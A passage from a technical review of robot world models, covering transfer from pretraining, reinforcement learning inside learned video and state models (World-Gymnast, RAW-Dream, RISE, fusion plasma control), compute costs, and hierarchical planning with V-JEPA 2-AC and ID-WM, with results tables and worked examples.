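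LAC-WM, the latent-action model described earlier, comes from a different team than A2World and addresses the same problem for images. The LAC-WM paper compares it with a model that receives each body's real commands through a separate encoder. Each model was pretrained on the same recordings of people and robots, then adapted to a new robot, which used the model to plan its actions.

On a version of LIBERO with changed objects and positions, planning succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time with latent actions and 82.4 per cent with real commands. The paper reports an improvement of up to 46.7 per cent for a robot with multi-fingered hands. This may be a relative improvement, because the 11.7 per cent improvement it reports for LIBERO is relative to the 82.4 per cent success rate.

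As the number of bodies in pretraining grew, planning on the new robot improved with latent actions and got worse with real commands. This difference depended on whether the model had a common code for similar movements by different bodies. Without that code, the network treats a human hand and a gripper closing on a cup as unrelated events, which compete for its parameters.

### What separates success from failure

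Korniak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that new tasks must have something in common with old ones. They tested a pretrained value model, and also used RL to improve the VLA on up to 144 picking tasks before measuring its success on tasks it had not practised. Success rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes, and by up to 39 points for new objects. Practising only one task tended to make the robot worse at picking up new objects.

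Transfer depended on the shape of the objects. Practice with a spatula helped with knives more than practice with boxes did, presumably because the two need a similar grasp. Practising with boxes in sixteen scenes hardly helped with new objects, but practising with eight different objects in one scene each did help. Wine bottles were an exception to the general improvement. Even after 144 tasks, the version that retrained the VLA picked them up in only 12 per cent of attempts, well below the original VLA. On LIBERO, where the tasks have less in common, practising up to 64 of them did not improve performance on the rest.

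A larger model reduces the competition between unrelated tasks, but those tasks still don't share dynamics. Even Kim's largest shared Atari model performed worse than single-game models.

More surprisingly, most of the gain from pretraining came without action labels, even though passive video can't reveal what an action does. Zhou and colleagues kept all their gripper video in pretraining and changed only how much of it had action labels. Success in altered scenes was 34.6 per cent without the extra pretraining, 46.7 per cent with no labels on the video and 51.3 per cent with all of them, so nearly three-quarters of the gain came without labels. In A2World the share was about two-thirds.

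This is consistent with the theory, because both policies later learned from demonstrations that included actions. By then they mainly needed help recognising objects and scenes that looked different, which ordinary video can provide. In SWAM, better captions had a larger effect than action labels. Replacing short descriptions with detailed ones that also covered the surroundings raised success in altered scenes from 47.2 to 55.0 per cent. A robot that plans needs action labels more, because it must predict the results of actions nobody demonstrated.

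Easy benchmarks can completely hide the benefit of pretraining. On ordinary LIBERO, A2World's policy could improve on its score from a generic start by at most 3 percentage points. In SWAM's tidy scenes, its rival OpenWAM scored slightly higher than SWAM, at 89.3 per cent against 88.1, but in altered scenes OpenWAM scored 48.7 per cent and SWAM 61.6. Another rival, Fast-WAM, fell from 77.8 per cent to 1.9 when the scenes were altered.

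Altered scenes are a better test, but they mostly test vision. They change the lighting, background, camera or object positions, and a policy can cope with all of these by recognising and locating the objects. None of the changes in A2World's or SWAM's simulated tests makes an object heavier or a surface more slippery, and knowledge of dynamics should matter most for changes like those.

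## Can machines be trained inside a learned model?

Most of the robot policies compared so far learned by copying demonstrations. Copying requires little knowledge of what happens when a movement goes wrong, but RL depends on that knowledge because the policy improves by comparing its failures with its successes. A robot can therefore train with RL in a world model only if the model predicts both failures and successes well enough.

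Researchers test this by training a policy in the learned model, moving it to the real machine and counting how often it succeeds. They have tried this on robot arms, humanoids, four-legged robots and experimental fusion devices.

### One round of practice in predicted video

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, combine three existing networks. The policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that had already learned by imitation from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of a small WidowX arm. The world model is WorldGym, a video generator with about 600 million parameters that learned from the pooled robot data of Open X-Embodiment. The judge is GPT-4o, a VLM. To set up a new task, an engineer supplies one image and a written instruction. Training then goes as follows:

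1. The policy receives the image and the instruction, such as "put carrot on plate", and chooses the next five movements. It chooses partly at random, so that repeated attempts differ.
2. The world model receives the image and the five movements, and generates the frames that should follow.
3. The policy receives the newest frame and chooses five more movements. The two networks take turns like this for up to 40 steps. After the first image, the policy sees only generated frames.
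4. GPT-4o examines the video and returns 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 if it did not.
5. After eight rollouts from the same image, the system compares the eight verdicts and adjusts the policy.

The comparison follows an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each rollout gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (verdict − group's mean verdict) / group's standard deviation

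Suppose the carrot reaches the plate in three of the eight videos. The mean verdict is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.518, which gives:

| Rollouts | What the video shows | Verdict | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The carrot ends up on the plate | 1 | (1 − 0.375) / 0.518 = +1.21 |
| 5 | The gripper misses or drops the carrot | 0 | (0 − 0.375) / 0.518 = −0.72 |

Training then makes every movement in the three successful rollouts more likely and every movement in the other five less likely. This is crude, because a successful rollout can include movements that didn't help. But over many groups, useful movements appear more often in successful rollouts, so their probability rises.

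The algorithm limits how much each update changes the policy. For every movement, it computes the ratio of the movement's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage to get a score. The score stops improving once the ratio rises above 1.28 after a success or falls below 0.8 after a failure. If the old policy chose a movement 10 per cent of the time, raising that beyond 12.8 per cent after a success or lowering it below 8 per cent after a failure does not improve the score further in that update. The updated policy then produces new rollouts and the cycle starts again.

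Successes count for more when they are rare. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.47 and each failure gets −0.35. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no learning signal and World-Gymnast discards it. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time.

*Physical Canvas* (2026) reports results that fit this. Its world model predicts touch as well as images. RL in that model raised a strong policy's average success rate on four real tasks from 59.1 to 67.5 per cent, and a weak policy's from 11.2 to 16.6 per cent. The weak policy's success rate stayed at zero on two of the four tasks.

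The calculation also shows how much harm a wrong prediction can do. If the carrot in one of the three successful videos stuck to the gripper in a way no real carrot would, the correct verdict would be failure, and the rollout's advantage would be −0.54. Instead it would get +1.21, and training would reinforce the movements that produced the error.

### World-Gymnast on a real arm

Sharma and colleagues trained a policy in the model on 17 tasks, such as putting an eggplant into a pot and lifting a battery. They then tested the policy on four other tasks with a real WidowX arm, using AutoEval, a public test station that runs and resets trials automatically. Each policy attempted each task 50 times, in five batches of ten.

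They compared it with the imitation policy it had started from, and with the same starting policy after RL in SIMPLER, a conventional physics simulator that includes digital copies of the four test scenes. In the table, the figures after ± are standard errors:

| Task | Imitation only | RL in the simulator | RL in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
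| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

The average was 67.5 per cent after RL in the world model, 45 per cent after RL in the simulator and 28.5 per cent with imitation alone. RL in the simulator did better at closing the drawer, but the difference could be due to chance. On that task, RL in the world model did no better than imitation alone.

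The large gains on the eggplant tasks are good evidence that practice in generated video can carry over to a real arm. They are more striking because training in the simulator included the four test tasks, while training in the world model did not.

The table's comparison with the simulator is imperfect because training in the simulator used a different reward. The starting policy rarely finished a task in SIMPLER, so nearly every group would have consisted of eight failures. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit there for steps such as grasping and lifting the object. A policy could collect much of that credit by holding an eggplant without putting it down, so the reward may explain part of the simulator's poor result.

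The test setting also resembled the training data. The world model trained on pooled data that included BridgeData V2, and AutoEval's tasks come from the same distribution, with the same kind of arm. The instructions and starting images were new, but the robot and its surroundings were not. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the first image is far from the model's training data.

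Within that range, one world model served every task without retraining, which is the kind of reuse that separating dynamics from reward is meant to allow. It also made the tasks easy to vary. An image editor added distracting objects to the starting pictures, and a few new instructions turned existing pictures into new tasks. These additions raised success from 74 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, but Sharma and colleagues measured this only inside the world model, where the policy had practised.

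The model can also help a robot prepare for one particular scene. When the policy practised from the first image of the drawer test, its success at closing the real drawer rose from 62 to 100 per cent. The policy generally became worse at the other tasks, so a robot trained this way would need a separate copy for each job.

A simpler way to use the same model is to generate many attempts, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate them. With the same amount of generated experience, the resulting policy succeeded 29 per cent of the time on average across the four tasks, barely better than the starting policy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a policy trained this way overfits to the generated videos and is harmed more by wrong predictions and wrong judgements of success.

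### Tasks the model was never tuned for

Many systems of this kind need thousands of attempts at the target task to train the world model and the judge. If each new task requires that much data, the world model saves little. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether both parts can work without this data. The system, RAW-Dream, uses a frozen world model and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM, as the judge. It also discards any apparent success that does not recur when the world model generates the same attempt again.

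They trained the world model on varied attempts at the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, part of the simulated LIBERO benchmark. The new tasks came in four groups of ten, with different layouts, objects or goals, or longer sequences of actions. The policy saw one demonstration of each new task and then practised by RL. The middle column counts the demonstrations and attempts that each method used from every group of ten:

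| How the policy learned the new tasks | Real examples used | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 43.4% |
| Then RL in the frozen world model | 10 | 52.3% |
| Then RL in a world model that had also trained on the 10 demonstrations | 10 | 57.1% |
| Then RL in a world model fine-tuned on 500 attempts | 510 | 66.0% |
| Then RL in a world model trained only on the new tasks | 2,510 | 60.9% |
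| Then RL in LIBERO itself, short run | 522 | 47.9% |
| Then RL in LIBERO itself, long run | 2,570 | 58.8% |

RL in the frozen model added almost 9 percentage points without further data. It did better than a short run of RL in LIBERO itself, even though every outcome and reward there was correct, because practice in the model is not limited by the supply of real attempts. The broad training also helped later, and a model trained on the 90 old tasks and then on 500 attempts at the new ones was more useful than a larger model trained only on 2,500 attempts at the new ones.

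The benefit depended heavily on how unfamiliar the new tasks looked. The frozen model's video predictions were worst with new objects, where RL raised success only from 46.4 to 47.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on 500 attempts raised success to 79.8 per cent. On the long tasks, whose scenes were the most like the old ones, RL in the frozen model added 15.6 percentage points, while the long run in LIBERO added 2.2.

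Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a real AgileX Piper arm. They trained the world model on Open X-Embodiment and then on about four hours of play, in which a person steered the arm around a table and did whatever came to mind. The policy got three demonstrations of each new task and practised in the frozen model. In 30 attempts per task, its average success rate rose from 50.0 to 71.7 per cent. It rose from 40 to 50 per cent at stacking blocks, from 73 to 90 at placing a pot on a stove, from 37 to 67 at putting a spoon in a bowl and from 50 to 80 at putting a cup in a pot.

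This is the most direct evidence that a world model can be reused for new tasks on real hardware. The stacking result rests on three extra successes, but the overall increase, from 60 to 86 successes in 120 attempts, is too large to attribute to chance. However, the tasks were only moderately novel. The arm was the same as in the play data, only the arrangement of the scenes was entirely new, and the play may have included similar movements.

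### Moving bricks, zips and cardboard flaps

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, gave a two-armed robot harder tasks than picking up a spoon, which involves only brief contact. The robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack clothes into a backpack and zip it up, and close a cardboard box by folding its flap and tucking in the tab. In tasks like these, a small slip early on can ruin the attempt.

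They doubted that a model could predict a whole attempt accurately, so RISE never waits for the end. The world model predicts the result of one short sequence of movements, and a separate value model scores each predicted frame by how close it is to completing the task. The advantage is then:

advantage = average score of the predicted frames − score of the present frame

If the present frame scores 0.40 and the predicted frames average 0.46, the reward for the movements is +0.06. The system learns from this reward immediately. It continues a rollout for at most two sequences before returning to a recorded starting point, which leaves little time for prediction errors to build up.

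RISE also updates the policy differently from GRPO. During training, the policy receives the advantage as an extra input and learns which movements go with high and low advantages. On the real robot, the system always sets this input to its highest value so that the policy produces the movements that go with it.

| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack | Box closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (the VLA π0.5) | 35% | 30% | 35% |
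| Imitation plus human corrections | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Online RL with PPO | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Online RL that leaves the VLA's weights alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| RL on recorded attempts (RECAP) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The most informative comparison is with RECAP, which used the same starting policy and recorded data. Another test, on brick sorting, isolated the effect of the world model's predictions. Training on recordings alone gave 35 per cent success. Success was 40 per cent when the policy could also propose new movements from recorded situations, and 70 per cent when it could continue from situations the world model predicted. Most of the gain seems to have come from practice in situations that were not in the recordings.

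The policy still needed recordings as well as practice in the model. When recordings made up only 10 per cent of the training examples, the policy forgot much of what it had learned and sorted the bricks successfully in 5 per cent of attempts. Its success rate was 50 per cent when recordings made up 60 per cent of the examples, but only 30 per cent when they made up 90 per cent.

Yang and colleagues trained the RISE world model once on large collections of robot data, then fine-tuned it separately for each task, along with a new value model. RISE therefore supports reusing a world model as a shared starting point, but not the idea that one finished model can serve every task.

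*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps rollouts short, by starting them from recorded moments throughout a task instead of always from the beginning. Adding separate random noise to each movement makes the arm jitter in ways that are absent from the training data, which makes the predictions worse. The policy therefore explores by shifting a whole sequence of movements by the same random amount. Across six real tasks, the average success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than with imitation.

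### Walking, pushing and learning from scratch

All these arms began with a policy that could already do part of the job, but earlier work showed that a robot could also learn without such a policy. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues applied the Dreamer algorithm directly to physical robots. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or anyone resetting it. When the researchers pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up quickly. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects from camera images, and a wheeled robot learned to drive to a target.

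An hour was enough because the robot did most of its practice in the model. While the robot moved and collected data for a world model, its policy trained on imagined rollouts. These rollouts took little compute because the model predicted compressed codes instead of images. Oh explains that models of this type use a decoder to turn codes back into images only when training the model or inspecting its predictions.

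Wu and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings on every robot, but each robot learned its own model from scratch. *DayDreamer* therefore showed that a learned model can reduce the practice needed on hardware, but it did not test whether that model would help with a second task.

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses no camera images. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, its model predicts 45 numbers that describe the body's speed and tilt and each joint's position, speed and torque. It bases each prediction on the previous 32 steps, or about two-thirds of a second. During training, it predicts eight steps in a row from its own earlier predictions, so it learns to cope with its small errors. Policies could then practise in the model for more than a hundred steps at a time, far longer than in RISE.

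The resulting policies ran on a real ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. The robots followed speed commands and kept their balance when something hit them. Two other model-based methods, including DreamerV3, did not produce a policy that could run on the robots.

The comparison with ordinary RL in a good physics simulator was closer:

| | RL in the learned model | RL in the simulator (PPO) |
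|---|---|---|
| Simulator steps used | 6 million | 250 million |
| Time to train the model | 50 minutes | none |
| Time to train the policy | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Score for following commands on the real robot | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At 50 steps a second, the learned model's 6 million steps amount to 33 hours of movement, and the conventional method's 250 million amount to 58 days. But the learned model's experience came from the same kind of simulator it was meant to replace. With that simulator available, the conventional method gave the same result in less than a fifth of the total time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that well-tuned RL in an accurate simulator still performs better in general.

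The researchers expect learned models to be most useful where no accurate simulator exists, but their results do not establish this because training from scratch was unstable. The policy exploited errors in the half-trained model, and online learning on the hardware remained difficult. Each robot also had its own model, and the hardware tests covered only one kind of task, following speed commands.

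*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) comes closer to that setting, with a real robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The policy trained from scratch, without demonstrations, inside a model of only 4 million parameters that had learned from four hours of play. The training method uses calculus to work out how a small change in each push would change the result, then adjusts the policy in the direction that helps, whereas GRPO compares random attempts.

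### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that holds a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place with magnetic fields. Fusion requires high pressure, which also makes the plasma more likely to develop a *tearing instability*, in which the magnetic field breaks up and the plasma can escape confinement. Physicists cannot reliably calculate when this will happen. They also cannot train an RL system by trial and error on a real tokamak, because experiments are expensive and a sudden loss of the plasma can damage the machine.

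In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy inside a model learned from records of many past experiments at DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States. The model predicts the plasma's pressure and likelihood of tearing from its measured state and the planned control settings. The policy controlled the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma, and its reward rose with pressure as long as the predicted likelihood of tearing stayed below a chosen threshold.

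In experiments on DIII-D itself, the policy kept the estimated likelihood of tearing below the threshold, even in conditions that favour tearing, while maintaining high performance. Preprogrammed control had struggled to do this because the safe range of settings changes during an experiment. The result comes from only a few experiments, and the threshold applies to the model's own estimate of the likelihood.

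Fusion researchers have also trained RL policies in simulators with hand-written physics. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Degrave et al., 2022) trained a policy in such a simulator, and the policy then controlled the shape and position of the plasma in TCV, a Swiss tokamak. The equations for magnetic fields are accurate enough for a policy trained this way to work on the real machine. Tearing instabilities are harder to compute, so a model learned from data is more useful for predicting them.

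Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) later combined the two approaches on TCV in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*. They put neural networks inside physical equations to predict how a plasma behaves as operators shut it down. The model learned from 311 experiments, only five of which were in the high-performance range that matters most for a future reactor. They used RL in this model to plan shutdowns that avoid instabilities, and the plans improved the results of real experiments. The model's predictions also remained accurate in a test with 20 per cent more current than usual.

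Each learned model covers a single machine and a single control problem. Neither study tested reuse across tokamaks, which would be particularly valuable because a new reactor has no past experiments to learn from.

### Simulators, reconstructed scenes and real hardware

The usual alternative to a learned model is a hand-built simulator with randomised physics. At the start of each attempt, the simulator picks new values for quantities such as friction, the weight of a cup or the strength of a motor, within ranges that the engineer chooses. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose exact values nobody knows. This method has been very successful for walking robots and for handling rigid objects. Its main drawback is the human work of building each scene and choosing sensible ranges, and soft materials such as clothes remain hard to simulate.

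Newer tools reduce that work by reconstructing a simulator from images of a real scene. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that captures the robot, its sensors and the objects around it, then generates thousands of variations. The company says policies trained entirely in these simulations have worked for hours on physical robots.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, compared a reconstructed simulator, a learned world model and real data on one robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot had to walk to a table and put a bottle in a box, carry a bottle to a basket on the floor, or lift a basket with both hands and bring it to a table. All the policies started from the same imitation policy, which had learned from 200 demonstrations per task in the reconstructed simulator. Each made 20 real attempts at each task:

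| Further training | Bottle in box | Bottle to floor basket | Two-handed basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23.3% |
| RL in the reconstructed simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| RL on 20 saved real attempts | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48.3% |
| RL in the world model | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75.0% |

RL in the reconstructed simulator made the robot perform worse. Chen and colleagues think the policy exploited small differences between the simulator's images and the real camera's. Success in the simulator was also a poor measure of progress. As the policy trained in the world model improved on the real robot, its success in the simulator stayed level on two tasks and fell on the third.

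The result still depended on the simulator, which supplied the first demonstrations and 11 hours of simulated play. The world model learned about contact and changing viewpoints from that play, and without it the average fell from 75.0 to 63.3 per cent. The world model then learned from the same 20 real attempts per task as the policy in the third row. This real data, which the simulator lacked, probably explains much of the world model's advantage.

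The third row is weak evidence about RL on hardware, because the policy learned only from 20 old recordings, half of them failures, and the robot never practised. *WorldSample* (2026) makes a fairer comparison with HIL-SERL, a method in which a real robot practises and a person steps in when necessary. Over five tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts on average. WorldSample, which adds generated experience to the real practice, succeeded in 82 per cent. On the hardest task, the rates were 10 per cent for HIL-SERL and 42 per cent for WorldSample.

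WorldSample also outperformed two methods that rely more heavily on generated rollouts and averaged 64 and 69 per cent. Its advantage was largest on insertion and assembly, where the quality of the generated rollouts limited the other methods, and smaller on pushing and pick-and-place tasks. When a task demands precision, generated experience may therefore work best as a supplement to real practice.

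On current evidence, a conventional simulator remains the better choice for walking, where the physics is well understood and the policy needs no camera. For arms that depend on camera images, learned models have performed better in most direct comparisons. But the developers of the learned models ran all of those comparisons, and they had more reason to tune their own systems than the alternatives. The tests of simulators are particularly limited, since World-Gymnast and WEVO each used only one simulator, and neither combined it with the best available methods for transfer to real robots.

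### What a large world model costs to run

Training on generated video replaces robot time with computing time, but it can save less time than expected. In *WEVO*, each task required 480 imagined attempts of up to 60 seconds, or at most eight hours of experience. Training took about 12 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 processors, and generating video took up three-quarters of that. One real robot working without a break could have collected as much experience in the same time. But the robot would have fallen and needed people to reset the scene, so using generated video was safer and more convenient, though not faster.

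Li and colleagues' model predicts a short list of numbers instead of images, and a policy could finish training inside it in five minutes. Video generators are much slower because they produce whole images and refine each one in repeated passes. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with three camera views, the Ctrl-World model produced 0.53 frames a second with 50 passes. For a camera that records ten frames a second, it would need 19 seconds of computing for each second of experience. Zhou and colleagues' own model produced 9.4 frames a second with five passes. Extra training let it work in a single pass, which raised its speed to 15 frames a second but made the images slightly less accurate.

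A learned model can be too slow to use for training. Yang and colleagues chose a generator that produces 25 time steps from several cameras in under two seconds, because NVIDIA's Cosmos took more than ten minutes. Sharma and colleagues made a batch of rollouts ten times faster by storing intermediate results instead of recomputing them, but their RL runs still occupied four H200 processors for one to two days.

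Methods that use calculus need extra computation to trace the effect of each action back through the whole model. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#101*, describes the system that pushed the T-shaped block as a way to avoid this. A large model generates the rollout, while a small one approximates how the result would change if the action were slightly different.

Preparing the world model can take more compute than using it. For RISE, general training took 16 H100s about seven days, or 112 processor-days. Fine-tuning for a task took another 24 processor-days, and the value model took 8. If ten tasks share the general training, each task's share is about 11 processor-days, but each still needs another 32 for fine-tuning and the value model. A frozen model like RAW-Dream's avoids the repeated fine-tuning but has lower success on unfamiliar objects.

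## Do learned models make more complex tasks possible?

Training inside learned models has mostly taught robots single short jobs, such as putting a spoon in a bowl. The hope is that the same models will let robots do longer and more varied work. If one model already contains the physics of a kitchen, each new skill should need less data. If the model can also predict where each skill leads, a planner should be able to chain skills into jobs that nobody demonstrated. Hou and colleagues argue that VLAs that react only to what they currently see struggle with long tasks, partly because they cannot anticipate how the world will change.

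The first half of this argument has some support. RAW-Dream's policy needed one to three demonstrations of a new task, and V-JEPA 2 needed none. The second half is harder, because long tasks give a robot many chances to fail.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose that clearing a table takes 20 steps, such as grasping a plate or opening the dishwasher, and that each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time regardless of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is:

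0.95²⁰ = 0.36

A robot that is good at every step therefore fails at the whole job nearly two times out of three. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The steps in a real task are not independent. A badly placed plate can spoil the next three steps, making results worse than those in the table. But if most failures have one cause, such as poor lighting, they will cluster in a few attempts, and more of the other attempts will have no failures.

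*ReEnvision* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures close to those in the table. Its system predicts how a deviation will affect the next few actions and repairs only those that need it. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the system completed 86.6 per cent of five-step chains, equivalent to 97.2 per cent per step. At that rate it should complete 75 per cent of ten-step chains. On a separate ten-step test it completed 63 per cent, up from 56 per cent.

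Recovering from failures helps more than a small gain in reliability. If the robot notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, the success rate per step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the 20-step job succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If it can retry only half of its failures, because the other half break a plate, the job succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

In *From Failures to Supervision* (2026), researchers trained a planner, which chooses a robot's high-level actions, to recover when an action fails. Before training, it completed none of the four longest test tasks, which took six to nine actions. Afterwards it completed three, though four tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate. The trained planner also recovered from 26 of 35 deliberate disturbances.

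A robot must detect an error before it can recover from it, and robots often fail to do so. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes two typical failures. In one, the robot pulled a microwave door in straight lines, so the door opened only partway. In the other, the robot had put a can in a basket by its second turn and only had to lift the basket. Instead, it went back to placing the can on its sixth turn, was distracted by a shoe on its thirty-fifth, and never lifted the basket.

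### How a robot plans with a world model

A planner with a world model is meant to avoid such failures by comparing the predicted consequences of many actions before the robot moves. V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, does this by model predictive control, planning again after every movement. The planner draws hundreds of random action sequences. For each one, the world model predicts the code of the final image, and the planner scores the sequence by how close this code is to that of a goal photograph. The planner then keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats the process several times before the robot moves.

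The refining procedure is called the *cross-entropy method*. Suppose the gripper has to move 8 centimetres to the right, and the first five random candidates are 12, 9, 5, 0 and −2 centimetres. If the model is accurate, it predicts that these moves will leave the gripper 4, 1, 3, 8 and 10 centimetres from the goal. The planner keeps the two closest, 9 and 5, and draws its next candidates from around their average, 7. After a few rounds, the candidates are close to 8.

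Planning with a learned model works well for one movement, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with each added step. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. Prediction errors also build up, which limits how far ahead it is safe to plan.

Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) point out in *ACID* that the usual score measures only how close the predicted final state is to the goal, not whether the robot could follow the predicted path. A planner can therefore prefer a sequence of actions because the model wrongly predicts that a cup will pass through the side of a box.

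### V-JEPA 2-AC in two new laboratories

V-JEPA 2-AC consists of a frozen video encoder and a 300-million-parameter predictor trained on top of it. The training data were robot clips of about four seconds, including failures, with no labels for the task or the outcome. The model was tested on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings, with a single ordinary camera for each arm.

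They compared it with Octo, a VLA that also takes a goal image and that they had fine-tuned on DROID. The figures are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
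| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

A robot has to grasp a box before it can place it, so the grasping trials must have been harder or judged more strictly. Even so, these are good results for a model that had no data from either laboratory and no training on any of the tasks.

These results are weaker evidence about long tasks, because people did the long-range planning. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The planner looked only one action ahead in the second laboratory, for which *V-JEPA 2* reports its settings.

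With V-JEPA 2-AC as the world model, the robot took 16 seconds to plan each action, or nearly five minutes for 18 actions. With a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, each action took four minutes, and the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### Letting the model choose its own subgoals

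*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests V-JEPA 2-AC without the extra photographs. Given only an image of the finished scene, the model failed every attempt to pick up and place a cup or a box. To move a cup across a table, the gripper must first go to the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal. When it does, a planner that always reduces the difference from the goal image won't move the gripper to the cup.

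The paper's remedy, HWM, adds a second world model that predicts in longer jumps. An upper planner uses it to find a rough route to the goal, and the first predicted stop on that route becomes the target for the ordinary planner. Both plan again after every step. On a real Franka arm, this form of hierarchical planning had these success rates:

| Method | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | 0% | 0% | 30% |
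| V-JEPA 2-AC with HWM | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on DROID | 68% | 36% | not reported |

The first two rows can be compared fairly because the lower level has the same design and training data in both. The results for the VLA π0.5 are less comparable because it received written instructions instead of an image.

The ordinary model needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the upper model needed one. The ordinary model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. Most of HWM's remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, perhaps because rough subgoals leave out details that a grasp depends on.

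An upper planner can also exploit its model by proposing subgoals that the robot can't reach. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, designed a system called ID-WM to prevent this. Its upper level is a diffusion model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic examples. Here each example is a state that the agent could reach from its present one within about 25 steps. Different random numbers give different reachable states, so the planner can search over the numbers as if they were actions:

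1. The upper planner samples 300 chains of five subgoals. It scores each chain by how close its last subgoal is to the goal, then refines the best ones.
2. The lower planner uses an ordinary action-conditioned model to find actions that lead to the first subgoal, and the agent carries them out.
3. The lower planner does the same for the other four subgoals, starting each time from wherever the agent has ended up.
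4. If the agent has not reached the goal, the upper planner makes a new chain, up to 15 times.

The upper planner's score includes a penalty for unusually large random numbers, which tend to produce impossible states.

Zhou and colleagues tested ID-WM only in simulation. In PushT, the hardest task, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position and then has to reach a target position itself. "More data" in the table means that the researchers shifted and rotated the recordings to create extra examples:

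| Task | Imitation | One-level planning | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized maze | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| Two rooms joined by a door | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| PushT, fixed target | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| PushT, random target | 21% | 21% | 77% |
| PushT, fixed target, more data | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| PushT, random target, more data | 15% | 10% | 100% |

The paper reports an average success rate of 96 per cent, up from 41 per cent with one-level planning, a relative gain of 135 per cent. The gain over imitation, the next best method, is 38.5 per cent. Four of the six rows are versions of PushT, so both averages depend heavily on that task. In the maze, one-level planning was already nearly perfect.

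Imitation did well when the target was always in the same place but failed when its position was random, while ID-WM could put together routes to places that were not the target in any recording. The hierarchy seems to matter more than the amount of computing. Letting the one-level planner replan three times as often took about as long as running ID-WM, but raised its success with random targets only from 21 to 28 per cent.

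The agent received exact positions in all these tests. With only camera images, ID-WM reached PushT targets 25 steps away in 90 per cent of attempts, targets 75 steps away in 50 per cent, and random targets in 26 per cent. One-level planning succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts at 25 steps, but never at 75 steps or with random targets.

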